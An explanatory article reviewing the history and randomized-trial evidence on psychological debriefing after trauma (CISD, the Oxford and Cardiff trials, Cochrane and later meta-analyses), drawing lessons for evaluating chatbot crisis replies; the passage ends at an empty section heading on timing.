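# Lessons from psychological debriefing for chatbot crisis interventions that feel helpful

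## What was psychological debriefing, and why did it spread before it was tested?

Psychological debriefing is a single session, soon after a traumatic event, in which people retell what happened, express their feelings and hear that their reactions are normal. Emergency services adopted it in the 1980s, and banks, schools and hospitals followed. Most participants said it helped. Researchers ran the first randomized trials only in the mid-1990s and found no benefit, and a few small trials also suggested harm. Chatbots are now in roughly the same position as debriefing was before those trials, and their steadying replies are similarly kind and plausible. Thirteen percent of people under 18 and 22 percent of those over 18 have gone to a chatbot for mental health advice, according to the National Academy of Medicine's *AI Chatbots For Mental Health*. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz,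 2026) describes chatbots as de facto mental health support for millions of people, some of them in crisis, with no clinical validation and no shared standards.

### Trauma, recovery and the need for a comparison

Debriefers hoped to prevent post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), a lasting illness after trauma, marked by intrusive memories, avoidance and constant alertness. *Psychological debriefing for preventing post traumatic stress disorder (PTSD)* (Rose, Bisson and colleagues, 2002), a review for the Cochrane Collaboration (a network that pools the evidence from medical trials), describes flashbacks in which a person acts or feels as if the event were happening again, nightmares, being easily startled, and brooding over why the event happened and how someone could have stopped it.

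Most people who live through a traumatic event do not develop PTSD. *Early Intervention for Trauma* (Litz, Gray and colleagues, 2002) estimates that 60 to 90 percent of people experience a potentially traumatic event at some point in life, and that about 8 or 9 percent ever develop PTSD. Nearly everyone has some symptoms in the first weeks after a trauma, but most survivors adapt within about three months. This fall in symptoms without treatment is called natural recovery. Not everyone recovers this way, and the paper cites a survey in which a third of people with PTSD had still not recovered after many years. So there was a real illness to prevent, but only in a minority of survivors, whom nobody could easily identify in the first week.

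Natural recovery also makes almost any early treatment look good. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 of 100 firefighters sleep badly in the week after a fire, and 15 still do three months later. A counsellor who had met all 100 on the third day could point to 35 recoveries, and the firefighters might well credit the counsellor. But the same 35 might have recovered without the meeting, or 40 might have, in which case it held five people back. The before-and-after figures can't show which is true. To find out, researchers run a randomized trial, in which they assign people by chance to an intervention or a comparison and can then attribute later differences to the intervention.

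It also matters what researchers measure. A process measure scores what the helper said or did, such as whether a facilitator covered every phase of a session or whether a chatbot's reply named a crisis line. An outcome measure scores how the person fares afterwards, such as their symptoms, suicidal thoughts or contact with care. OpenAI reported in its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) that it had worked with more than 170 mental health experts and had cut replies that fell short of its "desired behavior" by 65 to 80 percent. That reduction is a process measure because it describes the replies. Someone would have to follow the users to learn how they were a week later.

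The replies at issue are stabilization behaviour, meaning anything a chatbot does to steady a user in acute distress: acknowledging feelings, leading a grounding exercise (one that turns attention to the immediate surroundings), de-escalating, or referring the person to help. Debriefing overlaps with this a good deal, but it also asked people to go back over the worst of the event, which a steadying reply need not do.

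### What happened in a session

The best-known form is critical incident stress debriefing (CISD), a seven-phase group session for emergency workers that Jeffrey Mitchell, a former Baltimore County firefighter, published in 1983. A "critical incident" is an event that could overwhelm a person's usual ways of coping. In police work, according to *Critical Incident Stress Debriefing and Law Enforcement* (Malcolm, Seaton and colleagues, 2005), the team that runs the session includes at least one fellow officer and at least one mental health professional. Everyone who was at the incident is invited within days, regardless of how they are coping, and the session lasts three to four hours.

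In a hypothetical case, a fire crew and two paramedics attend a house fire in which a child dies. Three days later, eight of them meet in the station's training room with a counsellor and a firefighter from another town.

1. Introduction: the counsellor explains what is going to happen and that nothing said will leave the room. Someone asks whether the chief will hear about it. (This is a common worry, since people fear for their promotion.)
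2. Facts: each person says what their job was that night and what they saw. The driver gives times and street names.
3. Thoughts: the counsellor asks what went through their minds. A paramedic remembers thinking that the stairs would not hold. Thoughts come before feelings so that people can start at some distance from the event.
4. Reactions: the talk turns to the worst of it, and to what people felt then and feel now. The man who carried the child out starts to cry. The counsellor says that anyone would feel this way.
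5. Symptoms: the team describes common signs of stress, and two of the crew admit that they have barely slept.
6. Teaching: the team finds out what the crew already know about stress, corrects what they have wrong and suggests ways of coping.
7. Re-entry: the counsellor sums up, takes last questions and says where to find more help. The crew go back on shift.

Litz and colleagues say this is a lot to cover in one meeting. With eight people and four hours, each person has at most half an hour, including the time the team spends talking. The man who cried in the fourth phase and the seven people who watched him have to be ready for a lesson on stress soon afterwards.

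Debriefing draws on an old theory of emotion, which holds that talking early releases distress that silence would keep in. Rose and colleagues call this release "catharsis" and "ventilation". Kaplan, Iancu and Bodner (2001), in *A Review of Psychological Debriefing After Extreme Stress*, divide the method into ventilation with the support of a group, reassurance that the reactions are normal, and education about what to expect next. Dyregrov, in *Helpful and hurtful aspects of debrief groups*, adds the more cognitive idea that each person at a disaster sees only part of it, and a group can combine what its members saw into an account that makes sense.

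The argument for early debriefing was that the sooner the session took place, the less chance harmful habits of thought and behaviour had to set in. Kaplan and colleagues found no scientific evidence for this, and raised the possibility that an early session might instead disrupt the defences a person is using to cope. People may need time for their anxiety to subside before they can face the traumatic material, and a single session allows very little time for that.

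Debriefing had a plausible rationale, because established treatments for PTSD also ask patients to revisit the trauma. Litz and colleagues note that several phases of CISD resemble parts of those treatments. But therapists do this over many sessions with people who are ill, whereas debriefers held a single session for everyone exposed to the event, on the premise that exposure put them all at risk. The figures on natural recovery suggest that most participants had little need of prevention, and it is hard to see why one session would be enough for the few who did. The CISD manuals presented the session as a way to prevent PTSD, but they also recommended follow-up treatment for people with lingering symptoms.

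### From combat psychiatry to banks and schools

Debriefing began in the military. According to Litz and colleagues, commanders in both world wars gathered soldiers after a significant battle to share their stories, hoping to improve morale and prepare them for the next fight. Kaplan and colleagues trace the practice to S.L.A. Marshall, the chief combat historian of the US armed forces in the Second World War. Marshall interviewed small groups of survivors straight after an action to find out what had happened. The soldiers seemed to benefit from comparing accounts, and their units regained their cohesion, but Marshall wanted facts and did not try to deal with the soldiers' feelings.

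Battlefield psychiatrists had meanwhile learned to treat soldiers disabled by combat stress using three principles: proximity (treat the soldier near the front), immediacy (treat soon) and expectancy (let the soldier know that he is going back). Psychologists and psychiatrists developed group methods further during the wars in Korea and Vietnam. These treatments were judged by whether soldiers returned to duty, and by that test they did well. Raphael, Meldrum and McFarlane (1995), in *Does debriefing after psychological trauma work?*, point out that returning to duty is weak evidence of later health, because outcome studies suggested that soldiers who went back and experienced further trauma might suffer even higher rates of severe, chronic PTSD in the long run.

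Mitchell carried the approach into civilian life. Malcolm and colleagues date his work on CISD to the 1970s, and the paper that made it known appeared in 1983 in a journal for emergency medical workers. The original description was loose, covering any individual or group meeting with someone "who is able to help the person talk about his feelings" (quoted in Dyregrov, 1998, *Psychological Debriefing*). Dyregrov, who worked at a crisis psychology centre in Norway, had coined the broader name "psychological debriefing" in 1989 and tightened the definition to a group meeting in which people integrate a profound experience in thought, in feeling and as a group, "thus preventing the development of adverse reaction". Civilian debriefers were now promising to prevent an illness, whereas Marshall had wanted an accurate history and the army psychiatrists had wanted to return men to combat.

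During the 1990s Mitchell and a colleague, George Everly, built the session into a larger package, critical incident stress management (CISM). Malcolm and colleagues list ten components, including planning and stress training before any incident, a short "defusing" within 12 hours, CISD itself after one to ten days (or three to four weeks after a mass disaster), individual and family sessions, pastoral care and referral. When Litz and colleagues reviewed the field in 2002, nobody had run a controlled study of the components. Defenders of debriefing later argued that researchers had wrongly tested the session without the rest of the package.

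Debriefing began as a method for professionals who had witnessed other people's disasters, but it came to be used with nearly anyone who had been through something bad. Rose and colleagues found accounts of its use with police officers after shootings, train drivers who had witnessed deaths on the line, jurors from disturbing murder trials, soldiers on grave registration duty, and schoolchildren after an incident at their school. They also found accounts of its use with medical students whose patients had died, nurses in cancer care, rape victims, burns victims, and patients who had recovered from testicular cancer.

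Mitchell's manuals reserved CISD for emergency workers and certain bystanders. They said that direct victims, such as the seriously injured and the families of the dead, needed more than one session and should not attend. These limits seem to have been followed loosely in practice. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, more than 9,000 counsellors went to New York City to help rescue workers, families and direct victims, according to *Does Early Psychological Intervention Promote Recovery From Posttraumatic Stress?* (McNally, Bryant and Ehlers, 2003). Many of the counsellors assumed that a large number of New Yorkers were at high risk of PTSD, and hoped that early help would prevent it. Litz and colleagues report that thousands of office workers and others caught up in the World Trade Center attack "were apparently provided with variants of CISD", but nobody seems to have kept a good record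 of who received what. Several randomized trials had already appeared by then.

### Why organizations did not wait for a trial

The simplest reason debriefing spread is that people wanted to help. Rose and colleagues begin their review with the "deep humanitarian need" that people feel after a catastrophe, and note that until the 1980s help had mostly meant shelter and first aid. Raphael and colleagues examined whose needs a debriefing met. Survivors could speak about the event and regain some control. People who had not been directly affected could relieve some of their helplessness and their guilt at having come through unharmed. Managers could show concern. Kaplan and colleagues suggested that debriefing might also "help revive a sense of omnipotence in mental health professionals", their own profession. People could get all of these real satisfactions on the day of the debriefing, whatever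 happened to anyone's symptoms a year later.

Debriefing also appealed to emergency workers because it was not therapy. Mitchell and his colleagues presented CISD as a chance for normal people to share normal responses to an extreme event, with someone in the room who knew the job, so a firefighter could attend without becoming a patient. To protect that message and the group's confidentiality, CISD teams avoided formal assessment of symptoms and outcomes. This probably helped attendance, but it also meant that the teams ran sessions for years without collecting data that might have shown whether the sessions worked.

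Employers had financial and legal reasons to offer debriefing. Chronic PTSD costs a company money in sick leave, turnover and compensation, while a session takes an afternoon. According to Rose and colleagues, many companies based their policies on the assumption that debriefing could prevent PTSD and that offering it might reduce the threat of litigation from employees who developed PTSD later. Such a policy could presumably help a company in court whether or not the sessions prevented anything. Dyregrov reports the sort of result that impressed managers. An Australian bank introduced a CISM programme after a robbery, and sick leave and compensation claims fell by more than 60 percent from the year before, even though the robberies grew more brutal. The bank was not compared with a similar one without the programme, so the debriefings, the rest of the package or anything else the bank changed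 that year might have contributed to the drop.

Training also helped debriefing spread. More than 350 crisis response teams formed as CISM developed, and they belonged to the International Critical Incident Stress Foundation, whose members learn the physiology and psychology of stress and how to choose the right component of the package. Such a network spreads a method quickly and makes it look uniform. It also gives many people a stake in the method, and Litz and colleagues list providers' financial interests among the reasons debriefing stayed routine without sufficient evidence. A lack of training could also be grounds for objecting to an unfavourable study. Dyregrov objected to a British study of soldiers from the Gulf War partly because the researchers said they had used "Dyregrov's model", when he had developed no such model and had not trained them.

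Nearly all the evidence from before the trials was encouraging. Regehr's *Crisis Debriefing Groups for Emergency Responders* describes it as anecdotes, client satisfaction surveys and the impressions of group leaders. Malcolm and colleagues summarize several of the better studies among police and other emergency workers. In one, from 1993, Robinson and Mitchell (Mitchell invented the method) sent a questionnaire to people who had attended 31 debriefings, two weeks after each session. Sixty percent took part. They rated how strongly the incident had affected them at the time and how strongly it affected them when they answered, and the second rating was lower. Among emergency workers whose symptoms had eased, 96 percent attributed this partly to the debriefing. But natural recovery would also produce a drop over two weeks, and the study had no comparison group of people who hadn't been debriefed.

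A year later Smith and de Chesnay reported on ten officers in a South Carolina police department, nine of whom said that debriefing had helped to reduce their stress. The interviewer had also led their debriefings. Bohl's stronger 1991 study in Southern California compared 40 officers who had received a brief intervention with 31 who had not. Three months after an incident, the first group had fewer symptoms such as depression, flashbacks and anger. Department policy decided who got the session, so officers did not select themselves, but departments with such a policy may also have looked after their officers better in other ways.

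Summaries of this literature made the evidence look stronger than it was. In 1998, Everly, Boyle and Lating pooled ten studies of group debriefing and found a standardized mean difference (the gap between two group averages in units of standard deviation) of 0.54, a medium-sized benefit. Dyregrov cites the figure in defence of debriefing but concedes that the favourable studies share many faults with the critical ones, such as using one name for very different kinds of session, lacking control groups, or letting participants choose whether to attend. Averaging does not remove a bias that most of the studies share. The response to the 1995 bombing of the federal building in Oklahoma City, which killed 168 people, was also held up as a success on weak evidence. Rescue workers there had fewer problems than experts had predicted, and Malcolm and colleagues conclude that the response "proved"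 CISM effective if followed properly. But this compares the workers' problems with a prediction that may have been too pessimistic.

Most debriefing programmes were voluntary, but Rose and colleagues name bank employees in the UK and Australia, and some British police forces, as groups that had to attend. The CISD manuals said that attendance should be voluntary. Litz and colleagues doubted that this was enough, because a supervisor's warm encouragement can be hard to refuse, and a person who does attend may then feel pressure from the group to disclose. They worried that taking choice away from someone who had just been a victim would make them feel more like one. Kaplan and colleagues mention resentment and passive participation, and give the Americans held hostage in Iran as an example of enforced early intervention. Many of the hostages felt ready to fly home on their release, but they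 had to spend four days in seclusion in Germany before rejoining their families. Most later agreed that their first feelings had been too optimistic, though the researchers did not report how those kept there against their will felt about it. Compulsory attendance also made debriefing harder to test, because it left no one in the same workplace to compare with those who attended.

Researchers who did want a proper test faced obstacles. Disasters come without notice, so it is extremely hard to assess people beforehand, and a city in chaos is a poor place to run an experiment. A more awkward obstacle was that many people, as Litz and colleagues recount, thought it unethical to assign acutely distressed survivors to a group that would go without a potentially useful treatment. That objection assumes much of what a trial is supposed to find out, since survivors would lose nothing by missing a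 treatment that did nothing and would be better off without one that did harm.

### The call for trials

On June 10, 1995, the *British Medical Journal* published "Time for randomised controlled trials", an editorial in which the Australian researchers Raphael, Meldrum and McFarlane called debriefing "a powerful social movement" and reviewed the few studies that had compared debriefed and non-debriefed people. After a hotel fire in Norway, firefighters who attended a debriefing had the same scores for intrusive thoughts and avoidance as firefighters who had only talked among themselves. A year after two serious bus crashes, emergency workers who had been debriefed were doing worse than those who had not.

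Raphael and colleagues did not claim that debriefing had caused the difference. None of the studies were randomized, and the workers who went to a debriefing may have been more distressed to begin with. They thought harm was conceivable and worth investigating, and called for randomized trials with several outcome measures and repeated assessments over time. They also expected debriefing to continue for the time being, whatever its effects, because it met "some real and symbolic needs".

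Dyregrov replied in 1998 that the studies in the editorial did not justify such a negative picture, and that their quality gave no reason to stop debriefing people. Despite the heated argument, both sides thought the evidence was poor. They disagreed about what to do in the meantime, particularly whether supporters of a method already in use everywhere should have to prove that it worked, or critics should have to prove that it failed.

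The first randomized trials of interventions called debriefing were published in 1996, thirteen years after Mitchell's paper. (The Cochrane reviewers also found two older randomized studies, which predated both CISD and the formal diagnosis of PTSD, but Litz and colleagues set these aside because it is unclear what the participants had received.) Lee, Slade and Lygo visited women at home two weeks after a miscarriage. Hobbs, Mayou and colleagues saw people injured in road accidents, usually 24 to 48 hours after the crash. In both trials, the participant met alone with the debriefer for about an hour, so neither team tested Mitchell's design, in which a group of emergency workers talked over an incident they had attended together.

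## What did the randomized trials of debriefing find?

The 1996 trials and most later ones tested debriefing on individual patients. Nearly all the evidence that debriefing did harm comes from two trials, in Oxford and Cardiff, in which researchers followed patients for more than a year. The evidence that it did no good comes from many more trials.

### Road accidents in Oxford

Hobbs, Mayou and colleagues (1996), in *A randomised controlled trial of psychological debriefing for victims of road traffic accidents*, approached consecutive patients admitted to the John Radcliffe Hospital. They excluded patients who could not remember the accident and patients with no psychological symptoms, who were at low risk of later problems. Eight people refused. The researchers used a table of random numbers to assign the 106 who agreed, 54 to a debriefing and 52 to an assessment only.

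The sessions lasted an hour and usually took place within two days of the accident. A member of the research team went over the accident in detail with the patient and encouraged the patient to express feelings and describe how it had seemed at the time. The researcher then described common reactions, recommended talking about the experience rather than suppressing it, and advised a gradual return to road travel. Patients kept a leaflet with the same advice.

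The main measure was the Impact of Event Scale (IES), a questionnaire about intrusive memories and avoidance that runs from 0 to 75, with higher scores worse. According to Rose and colleagues' Cochrane review, the debriefed patients' average score rose from 15.1 to 16.0 over four months, while the controls' fell from 15.3 to 12.9. Chance could easily produce a gap that large. The debriefed patients also did worse on two subscales of the Brief Symptom Inventory, a general questionnaire about psychiatric symptoms. Hobbs and colleagues found no evidence that debriefing had helped and reported "indications that it might have been disadvantageous".

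Mayou, Ehlers and Hobbs (2000), in *Psychological Debriefing for Road Traffic Accident Victims*, followed up 61 of the 106 patients after three years, 30 debriefed and 31 controls. The two groups still did not differ reliably on the IES (P = 0.16, meaning chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in six). But the debriefed patients reported more anxiety, depression and hostility, more pain and more money problems, and they enjoyed being a passenger less. Six of the 30 described major chronic health problems, compared with one of the 31 controls.

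The trial's best-known result came when Mayou and colleagues divided the patients by their first IES score, counting 24 or more, roughly the top quarter, as high. Debriefing made no difference among the low scorers. Among the high scorers, the controls improved to about the level of the low scorers, while the debriefed patients still had symptoms three years after the accident. The difference was already present at four months. This is worrying, because the patients with the most to gain from a preventive session seem to have done worst. But the high scorers were only eight of the debriefed patients (27 percent) and nine of the controls (29 percent), so two or three people could have determined the result.

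### Burns in Cardiff

Bisson, Jenkins and colleagues (1997), in *Randomised controlled trial of psychological debriefing for victims of acute burn trauma*, recruited 133 adults from a burns unit in South Wales. An interviewer who did not know who had been debriefed saw 110 of the patients three and 13 months after the burn. At 13 months, 16 of the debriefed patients (26 percent) had PTSD, compared with four of the controls (9 percent).

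Bisson (2000) describes the same trial more fully in a doctoral thesis, *The Effectiveness of Psychological Debriefing for Victims of Acute Burn Trauma*. As a trainee army psychiatrist, Bisson had helped to plan early interventions for British soldiers in the Gulf War and had used debriefing in practice. The trial followed Dyregrov's method with small changes. A research psychiatrist or one of five burns nurses ran each session, and the nurses had no psychiatric training beyond their basic qualification and what Bisson taught them. Sessions took place an average of six days after the burn and lasted about 45 minutes, ranging from 20 minutes to two hours. Of the patients who gave an opinion, 52 percent called the session "definitely useful", but their opinions were unrelated to how they fared.

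Researchers usually express a difference like the one at 13 months as an odds ratio. The odds of an illness are the number of people who have it divided by the number who don't. This example uses the counts in Bisson's thesis, which differ slightly from those in the published paper, because the group sizes are clear. Among the 57 debriefed patients who completed the study, 15 had PTSD and 42 did not, so the odds were 15/42, or 0.36. Among the 46 controls, five had PTSD and 41 did not, so the odds were 5/41, or 0.12. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 2.93. The 95 percent confidence interval, which is roughly the range of true values that fit the data, runs from 0.98 to 8.80. Because it includes 1, the result narrowly misses conventional statistical significance.

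The published percentages, 26 and 9, give an odds ratio of about 3.6. The counts are 16 and 4 in the paper and 15 and 5 in the thesis. They differ by only one patient in each group, which suggests how little data the comparison is based on.

Most people who quote the trial use the Cochrane review's odds ratio of 2.51 (1.24 to 5.09) instead of either figure. Rose and colleagues calculated it from 36 PTSD cases among 77 debriefed patients and 14 among 56 controls. The trial found only 16 and 4 cases, but 20 debriefed patients and 10 controls had dropped out. Adding the dropouts gives 36 and 14, so the reviewers appear to have counted every patient who dropped out as having PTSD. If so, nobody had interviewed 30 of their 50 cases at 13 months.

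The formula is also different. Ordinary division of the odds would give 2.63 for these counts, but the reviewers used the Peto method, which starts from the number of cases to be expected if debriefing had no effect:

$$\text{OR} = \exp\left(\frac{O - E}{V}\right)$$

Here O is the observed number of cases in the debriefed group, 36, and E is the expected number. Of the 133 patients, 50 counted as cases and 77 were in the debriefed group, so E is 77 × 50/133, or 28.95. V is the variance of O, which measures how much O would vary by chance, and for these group sizes it is 7.66. The excess of 7.05 cases divided by 7.66 is 0.92, and the exponential of 0.92 is 2.51.

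Counting dropouts as ill is a common precaution, but here it lowers the estimate. If none of the dropouts had PTSD, the ordinary odds ratio would be 3.4. The dropouts may also have differed between the groups. If all the missing controls were ill and all the missing debriefed patients were well, the ratio would fall to 0.8, which would favour debriefing. The opposite assumption would raise it to 11. Neither extreme is likely, but they show that the estimate of 2.51 depends a good deal on how the missing patients are counted.

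The differences between the groups at the start are a bigger problem than the missing patients. By chance, the debriefed patients had worse burns, covering 6.3 percent of the body on average, compared with 4.2 percent for the controls. Fourteen of the 57 debriefed patients had been in an accident that also injured other people, compared with two of the 46 controls, and 54 percent of the debriefed patients had believed their life was in danger, compared with 37 percent of the controls.

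Bisson tried to allow for this imbalance. After adjustment for the first IES score alone, the debriefed patients were still clearly worse at 13 months (P = 0.009). Adjusting for burn size as well made the effect of debriefing indistinguishable from chance (P = 0.30). In a separate analysis of the interview scores, early depression and burn size predicted a bad outcome, and debriefing added nothing to the prediction. The published paper mentions the imbalance in its abstract, but the 26 and 9 percent figures have been repeated much more widely than this caveat.

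### The pooled results

Rose and colleagues found 15 randomized trials and excluded six, including three with women who had just given birth. They counted the other nine as usable, but had not yet worked out how to enter the results of one, a Dutch trial that also found no benefit. Most of the remaining trials were small. In one, the researchers assigned 40 road accident victims by coin toss, and the session lasted half an hour. In the miscarriage trial, a nurse assigned women alternately by odd and even numbers. Another team excluded people who became unduly distressed during the session, even though the trial was testing whether the session causes distress.

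The trials didn't all report PTSD the same way, so the reviewers compared symptom severity using the standardized mean difference (SMD). A positive SMD means the debriefed people had more severe symptoms than the controls.

| Time of measurement | Trials | People | SMD (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First scores, within a month | 5 | 393 | 0.12 (−0.08 to 0.32) |
| 1 to 4 months | 5 | 356 | 0.11 (−0.10 to 0.32) |
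| 6 to 13 months | 3 | 265 | 0.26 (0.01 to 0.50) |
| 3 years | 1 | 61 | 0.17 (−0.34 to 0.67) |

The review's forest plot, the chart that lists each trial's result above the pooled one, is the best source for checking the second row, because the review's text contains two misprints. The abstract omits the minus sign from the interval's lower limit, which makes the interval seem to exclude zero and the harm seem established. The results section gives the SMD as 1.11, which would mean a very large harm.

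Patients gave the Cardiff scores in the first row before any debriefing, as a comparison with Bisson's thesis confirms, although the review treats the row as an early result. The row therefore seems to be at least partly a baseline. If so, the people assigned to debriefing were already about a tenth of a standard deviation worse off at the start and were worse off by the same amount one to four months later, so debriefing apparently neither helped nor harmed them.

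At one to four months, the lower end of the interval, which is the most favourable to debriefing, was a reduction in symptoms of only a tenth of a standard deviation, about half of what researchers usually call a small effect. Debriefing did not clearly reduce PTSD diagnoses either. Across three trials with follow-up at three to six months, the odds ratio for PTSD was 1.17 (0.70 to 1.98). In a trial with victims of violent crime, which Rose also led, 18 of 54 debriefed people and 17 of 51 controls were classed as having PTSD at six months, as were ten in each group at the last follow-up. Debriefing also did no better than half an hour of education about stress. The reviewers concluded that any benefit found in larger trials would probably be small, and that compulsory debriefing should stop.

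People often cite this review as from 2010 because the Cochrane Library reissued it that year, but the reviewers last searched for trials in February 2005. They planned to add a large trial with soldiers in the next update, but that update does not seem to have appeared. They also said they could not comment on debriefing in groups or after mass disasters.

### How strong is the case for harm?

The row for 6 to 13 months is the only one in the table whose interval excludes zero, and it barely does. Two of its three trials found almost no effect (SMDs of 0.09 and 0.06), while the Cardiff trial found an SMD of 0.55. Without Cardiff, the weighted average would be about 0.07. The pooled evidence for more trauma symptoms in the long run therefore comes mostly from the Cardiff trial, whose groups had unequal burns.

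The review also found, in a result that gets less attention, that debriefed people were more depressed at 6 to 13 months (SMD 0.33, 0.09 to 0.58). The crime trial contributed as much to this result as the Cardiff trial did, and it would be useful independent evidence if its numbers were reliable. But the review gives the debriefed crime victims' average depression score as 21.1 in one place and 13.8 in another, and the second figure is identical to their PTSD score. Somebody probably copied a number into the wrong place, and neither figure should be given much weight until someone checks the original data.

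In the Oxford follow-up, too, the debriefed patients had worse injuries, especially to the arms and legs. Among the 17 high scorers the difference was large (an average severity of 2.0 against 1.2). Mayou and colleagues adjusted for this, and the effects mostly survived, though several had only what the researchers called marginal significance. The effect on pain held up best. Debriefing may have made people dwell on the accident and notice their pain more, or the adjustment may have failed, since a crude severity score cannot fully account for how bad a leg injury was. A leg injury is an obvious cause of pain and trouble at work three years later. An hour's conversation is a less obvious cause, so the breadth of the harm in Oxford is, if anything, more reason to suspect that the injuries explain it.

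Dropout makes the results harder to interpret. At four months, the Oxford team had lost 22 percent of the debriefed patients and 6 percent of the controls. Across the four trials in which the reviewers compared dropout, the rates were 25 percent with debriefing and 15 percent without. If people who felt better stopped answering letters, the debriefed patients who remained would look worse than the whole group was. If the most distressed dropped out, the trials would understate any harm. The Oxford patients lost at four months had resembled the rest at the start, but there is no way to know how they were doing by the end.

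The trials still give some support to the claim that debriefing causes harm. The two longest trials both pointed toward harm, and in Cardiff the gap in symptoms grew from an SMD of 0.05 before the session to 0.22 at three months and 0.55 at 13 months. If unequal injuries fully explained this gap, one might expect the debriefed group to have had clearly worse scores from the first week, although burns can leave scars and disability whose effects emerge only later. Retelling a trauma early could also plausibly hurt someone. Harm is therefore a reasonable suspicion, and that is enough to make compulsory sessions hard to defend, but the trials don't establish that debriefing causes harm, let alone how much.

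When Bisson adjusted for the size of the burns, the apparent harm from debriefing could be explained by chance, but there was still no sign of a benefit.

### The defence: the wrong people and the wrong session

Defenders of CISD objected that these trials had not tested it. Mitchell had meant it for emergency workers who had gone through an event together. The trials instead debriefed accident victims who were in pain and unprepared, either alone or with a partner, and often in under an hour. Stileman and Jones (2023), in *Revisiting the debriefing debate*, add that some facilitators had too little training, and that the sessions went through the event in detail when the model required only a brief overview.

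Critics of debriefing conceded much of this. Mayou and colleagues wrote that their session was shorter and less structured than Mitchell's or Dyregrov's, and that their findings did not apply to groups. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) acknowledged in 2005 that no trial of CISD in its original form had been good enough to include in its review.

The objection is fair, but it has limits. Organizations had been offering single sessions to burns patients, crime victims and people in road accidents for years, so the trials did test an existing practice. Mayou and colleagues pointed out that road accident victims could hardly meet as a group, since they have different accidents at different times. And even if the trials tested the wrong kind of debriefing, showing that group debriefing works would still require trials that randomized groups.

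This is hard to do after real emergencies. *The Effectiveness of Debriefing on the Mental Health of Rescue Teams* (Ancarani, Garijo Añaños and colleagues, 2025) describes one attempt with ambulance crews in British Columbia. Over 26 months, there were 50 calls about critical incidents and 18 people enrolled. Six of them did not complete the forms, and none received a formal debriefing.

Devilly and Annab (2008), in *A randomised controlled trial of group debriefing*, avoided the difficulty by using a video as the stressful event. An experimenter can show a video to everyone at a convenient time and assign people to groups without ethical problems. But a video is a weak substitute for a death at work, and very few people would develop PTSD from one, with or without a debriefing, so such an experiment could not show whether debriefing prevents PTSD.

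### Trials with soldiers and firefighters

Armies can randomize whole units, which made the first large trial of group CISD possible. Adler, Litz and colleagues, who published it in 2008, randomly assigned groups of US peacekeepers to CISD, a stress management class or a survey alone. Rose and colleagues, who had seen early results, counted 62 groups, 23 of them debriefed. Trained professionals led the sessions, and the researchers taped them to check that they followed the method. The soldiers were working people who had served together, so the trial addressed three of the defenders' complaints.

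CISD did not speed up recovery. According to Ancarani and colleagues, the published analysis covered 952 soldiers, and among those most exposed to stress on the mission, debriefed soldiers reported slightly fewer PTSD symptoms and less aggression than soldiers who took the class. They also felt better supported by the army than soldiers who only filled in the survey, but they had more alcohol problems than either group. A subgroup result in favour of debriefing deserves the same caution as the Oxford subgroup result against it. A defender of CISD could also say that these debriefings covered the stresses of a whole deployment, while Mitchell had designed CISD for a single incident a few days old.

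Tuckey and Scott's 2014 trial, of 67 firefighters who had attended a potentially traumatic event, came closest to Mitchell's original idea. Ancarani and colleagues report that the debriefed firefighters drank less and had a better quality of life than the others, but did no better on PTSD or general distress. This may be a real benefit that trials focused on PTSD would miss. But the alcohol result was the opposite among the peacekeepers, and in a small trial with several outcomes, one or two will often differ by chance. The trial was also much too small to rule out a useful effect on PTSD. Using data from 39 of the firefighters, Stileman and Jones estimated that symptoms were 0.15 worse in the debriefed group, with a margin of error of more than 0.6 either way.

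Some armies tried to improve on CISD. Adler, Bliese and colleagues (2009), in *Battlemind debriefing and battlemind training as early interventions with soldiers returning from Iraq*, randomly assigned platoons, totalling 2,297 US soldiers, to standard stress education, Battlemind debriefing, or Battlemind training in small or large groups. Battlemind teaches soldiers how habits that kept them safe in combat, such as constant watchfulness, can cause trouble at home. Among soldiers who had seen a lot of combat, those given the Battlemind debriefing had fewer PTSD symptoms, less depression and better sleep than those given the standard education.

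This is the most encouraging randomized result for anything called debriefing. But the small-group training also helped soldiers with heavy combat exposure, so the benefit may have come from the lessons about coming home rather than from talking about events. The result is therefore weak evidence for CISD.

In a trial of 2,368 military rescuers after the Wenchuan earthquake in China, Wu and colleagues (2012) compared ordinary debriefing with a version that added exercises to build cohesion within the unit, and with a control group. According to Ancarani and colleagues, the version with cohesion training reduced PTSD, anxiety and depression more than ordinary debriefing did. Stileman and Jones put the effect of debriefing in this trial at −0.03, which is practically zero (as in the Cochrane table, a negative number favours debriefing). This result is important because the trial had the largest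 sample of the randomized trials they pooled. Ancarani and colleagues reviewed six studies and concluded that the evidence did not clearly support CISD. They found no reports of harm apart from the peacekeepers' drinking.

### The meta-analysis of work-related trauma

Stileman and Jones wanted to evaluate debriefing more fairly than the Cochrane reviewers had. They restricted their analysis to trauma at work and included studies without randomization because good trials are hard to run after a disaster. Their analysis covered 21 studies and 3,744 people, and the results depended heavily on study design. Studies that compared people before and after a debriefing had an average SMD of −1.78, a very large benefit. Controlled studies without randomization averaged −0.19, and randomized trials averaged −0.05 (−0.20 to 0.10).

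Natural recovery made debriefing look much more effective in studies with no comparison group. Nearly all of the benefit disappeared in studies that had one, and most of what was left disappeared when people were randomly assigned to debriefing. Stileman and Jones excluded the before-and-after studies for this reason. The remaining 17 studies gave an SMD of −0.11 (−0.28 to 0.07), too small and uncertain to distinguish from no effect. In the studies that followed people for seven months or more, the SMD was 0.07 in the opposite direction.

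Their only significant result was an SMD of −0.19 (−0.37 to −0.02), which they found when they restricted the analysis to single-session debriefings. They suggested, based on this result, that the Cochrane reviewers' verdict, "either equivalent to, or worse than" no intervention, may have been premature. This is the best statistical evidence that defenders of debriefing have, but it is not very strong. It came from one of many subgroup comparisons, and the analysis mixed randomized trials with weaker studies, including some whose control groups came from a different occupation or area.

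The restriction changed the result largely by removing unfavourable studies. One of these was a trial with researchers in Uganda who had interviewed children about violence. The debriefed group reported markedly more stress than the controls (an SMD of 0.62 among 52 people). Stileman and Jones note that the interviews had not raised the researchers' distress, so debriefing had little to relieve.

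Stileman and Jones found no difference between studies that kept to the seven phases and those that did not (P = 0.88), although the results of the faithful ones were more alike. This is evidence against the defenders' claim that earlier trials failed because they strayed from the proper method. Group and individual sessions did not differ reliably either. The group evidence gives no good reason to think that CISD prevents PTSD and little reason to think that it causes it. A small benefit among workers with heavy exposure remains possible. The harm found in Oxford and Cardiff was among injured people debriefed without a group, so writers who apply it to fire crews are going beyond the trials.

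### Does the timing matter?

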